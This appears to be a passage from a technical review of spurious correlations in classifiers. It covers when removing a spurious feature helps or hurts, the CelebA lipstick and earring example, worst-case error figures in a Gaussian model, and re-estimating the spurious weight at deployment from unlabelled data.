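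They also show that removing the spurious feature can hurt even when the core features are noiseless. Suppose the target is $2z_1 + 2z_2$ and the spurious feature is $z_1 + \alpha z_2$. The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so it doesn't determine the weight on $z_2$. Without the spurious feature, the smallest-norm model puts a weight of 2 on $z_1$ and 0 on $z_2$. With it, the smallest-norm model puts a weight of 1 on the spurious feature and 1 on $z_1$, which amounts to 2 on $z_1$ and $\alpha$ on $z_2$. The correct weight on $z_2$ is 2, so the spurious feature helps if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and hurts outside that range.

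The effect of removing a spurious feature depends on directions that the training data don't cover, and it can differ between groups. Khani and Liang prove that removal isn't guaranteed to help, even when the spurious feature is independent of the target in the dataset. Removing one spurious feature can also increase reliance on another. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour in CelebA, a network that predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick became more sensitive to earrings. They propose training a core-only model with additional unlabelled data. This model had about the same average accuracy as the full model, without the full model's sensitivity to the spurious feature.

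The case for removing the spurious feature is strongest when nothing is known about deployment. In the Gaussian model, the core-only classifier has the same error at every $q$, and no other rule has a lower error at $q = 0.5$, so no rule can guarantee a lower error if $q$ could be anything. Because the error is linear in $q$, a developer who cares about the average error over several possible deployments needs to know only the mean of $q$. With a mean of 0.7, removal is slightly better at $\sigma = 1$ and slightly worse at $\sigma = 2$.

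If the developer knows that the agreement won't fall below some level above 0.5, the rule with the lowest worst-case error uses the spurious weight that is optimal for that level. If that level is 0.6 and $\sigma = 2$, the error is at most 29.4%, and it falls to 21.1% if the agreement turns out to be 0.9. The core-only classifier has an error of 30.9% in both cases. The gain from keeping some of the spurious weight is smaller when the core feature is less noisy. At $\sigma = 1$, the corresponding errors are 15.4% and 12.4%, compared with 15.9% for the core-only classifier.

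Re-estimating the spurious weight in deployment, as *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proposes, could do better still. In the Gaussian model, this needs no new labels. If the core feature alone is right with probability $c$, its predictions agree with the spurious attribute at the rate

$$r = qc + (1-q)(1-c), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{r - (1-c)}{2c-1}.$$

One can measure $r$ on unlabelled examples and solve for $q$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a true agreement of $q = 0.1$, $r$ is about 0.23. A rule with the corrected weight has an error of 7%, compared with 16% for the core-only classifier and 49% for the original rule. A reversed correlation is as useful as the original one if the classifier's weight is corrected for the reversal.

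This method depends on $c$ staying the same and on the two features being independent given the label. It also becomes less precise as core noise increases, because the formula multiplies any error in $r$ by $1/(2c-1)$. That factor is about 1.5 at $\sigma = 1$ and 2.6 at $\sigma = 2$, so the same precision requires roughly three times as many unlabelled examples at $\sigma = 2$ as at $\sigma = 1$. If the core feature is completely uninformative, $r$ is 0.5 whatever $q$ is, and the method fails.

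The decision could also vary from image to image. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that it hides the stick. They count the flame as a spurious feature, but in such a picture it is the best evidence available. Their training method adds random noise outside the core region if the image has a mask marking that region, and otherwise leaves the image unchanged. Combined with a penalty on sensitivity to the other regions, this raised accuracy over ERM by 12 percentage points on images with noisy surroundings and by about half a point on clean images. However, the core regions in clean ImageNet photographs are mostly visible, so we can infer little from these results about how much accuracy the method would lose on a dataset where the core feature is usually obscured.
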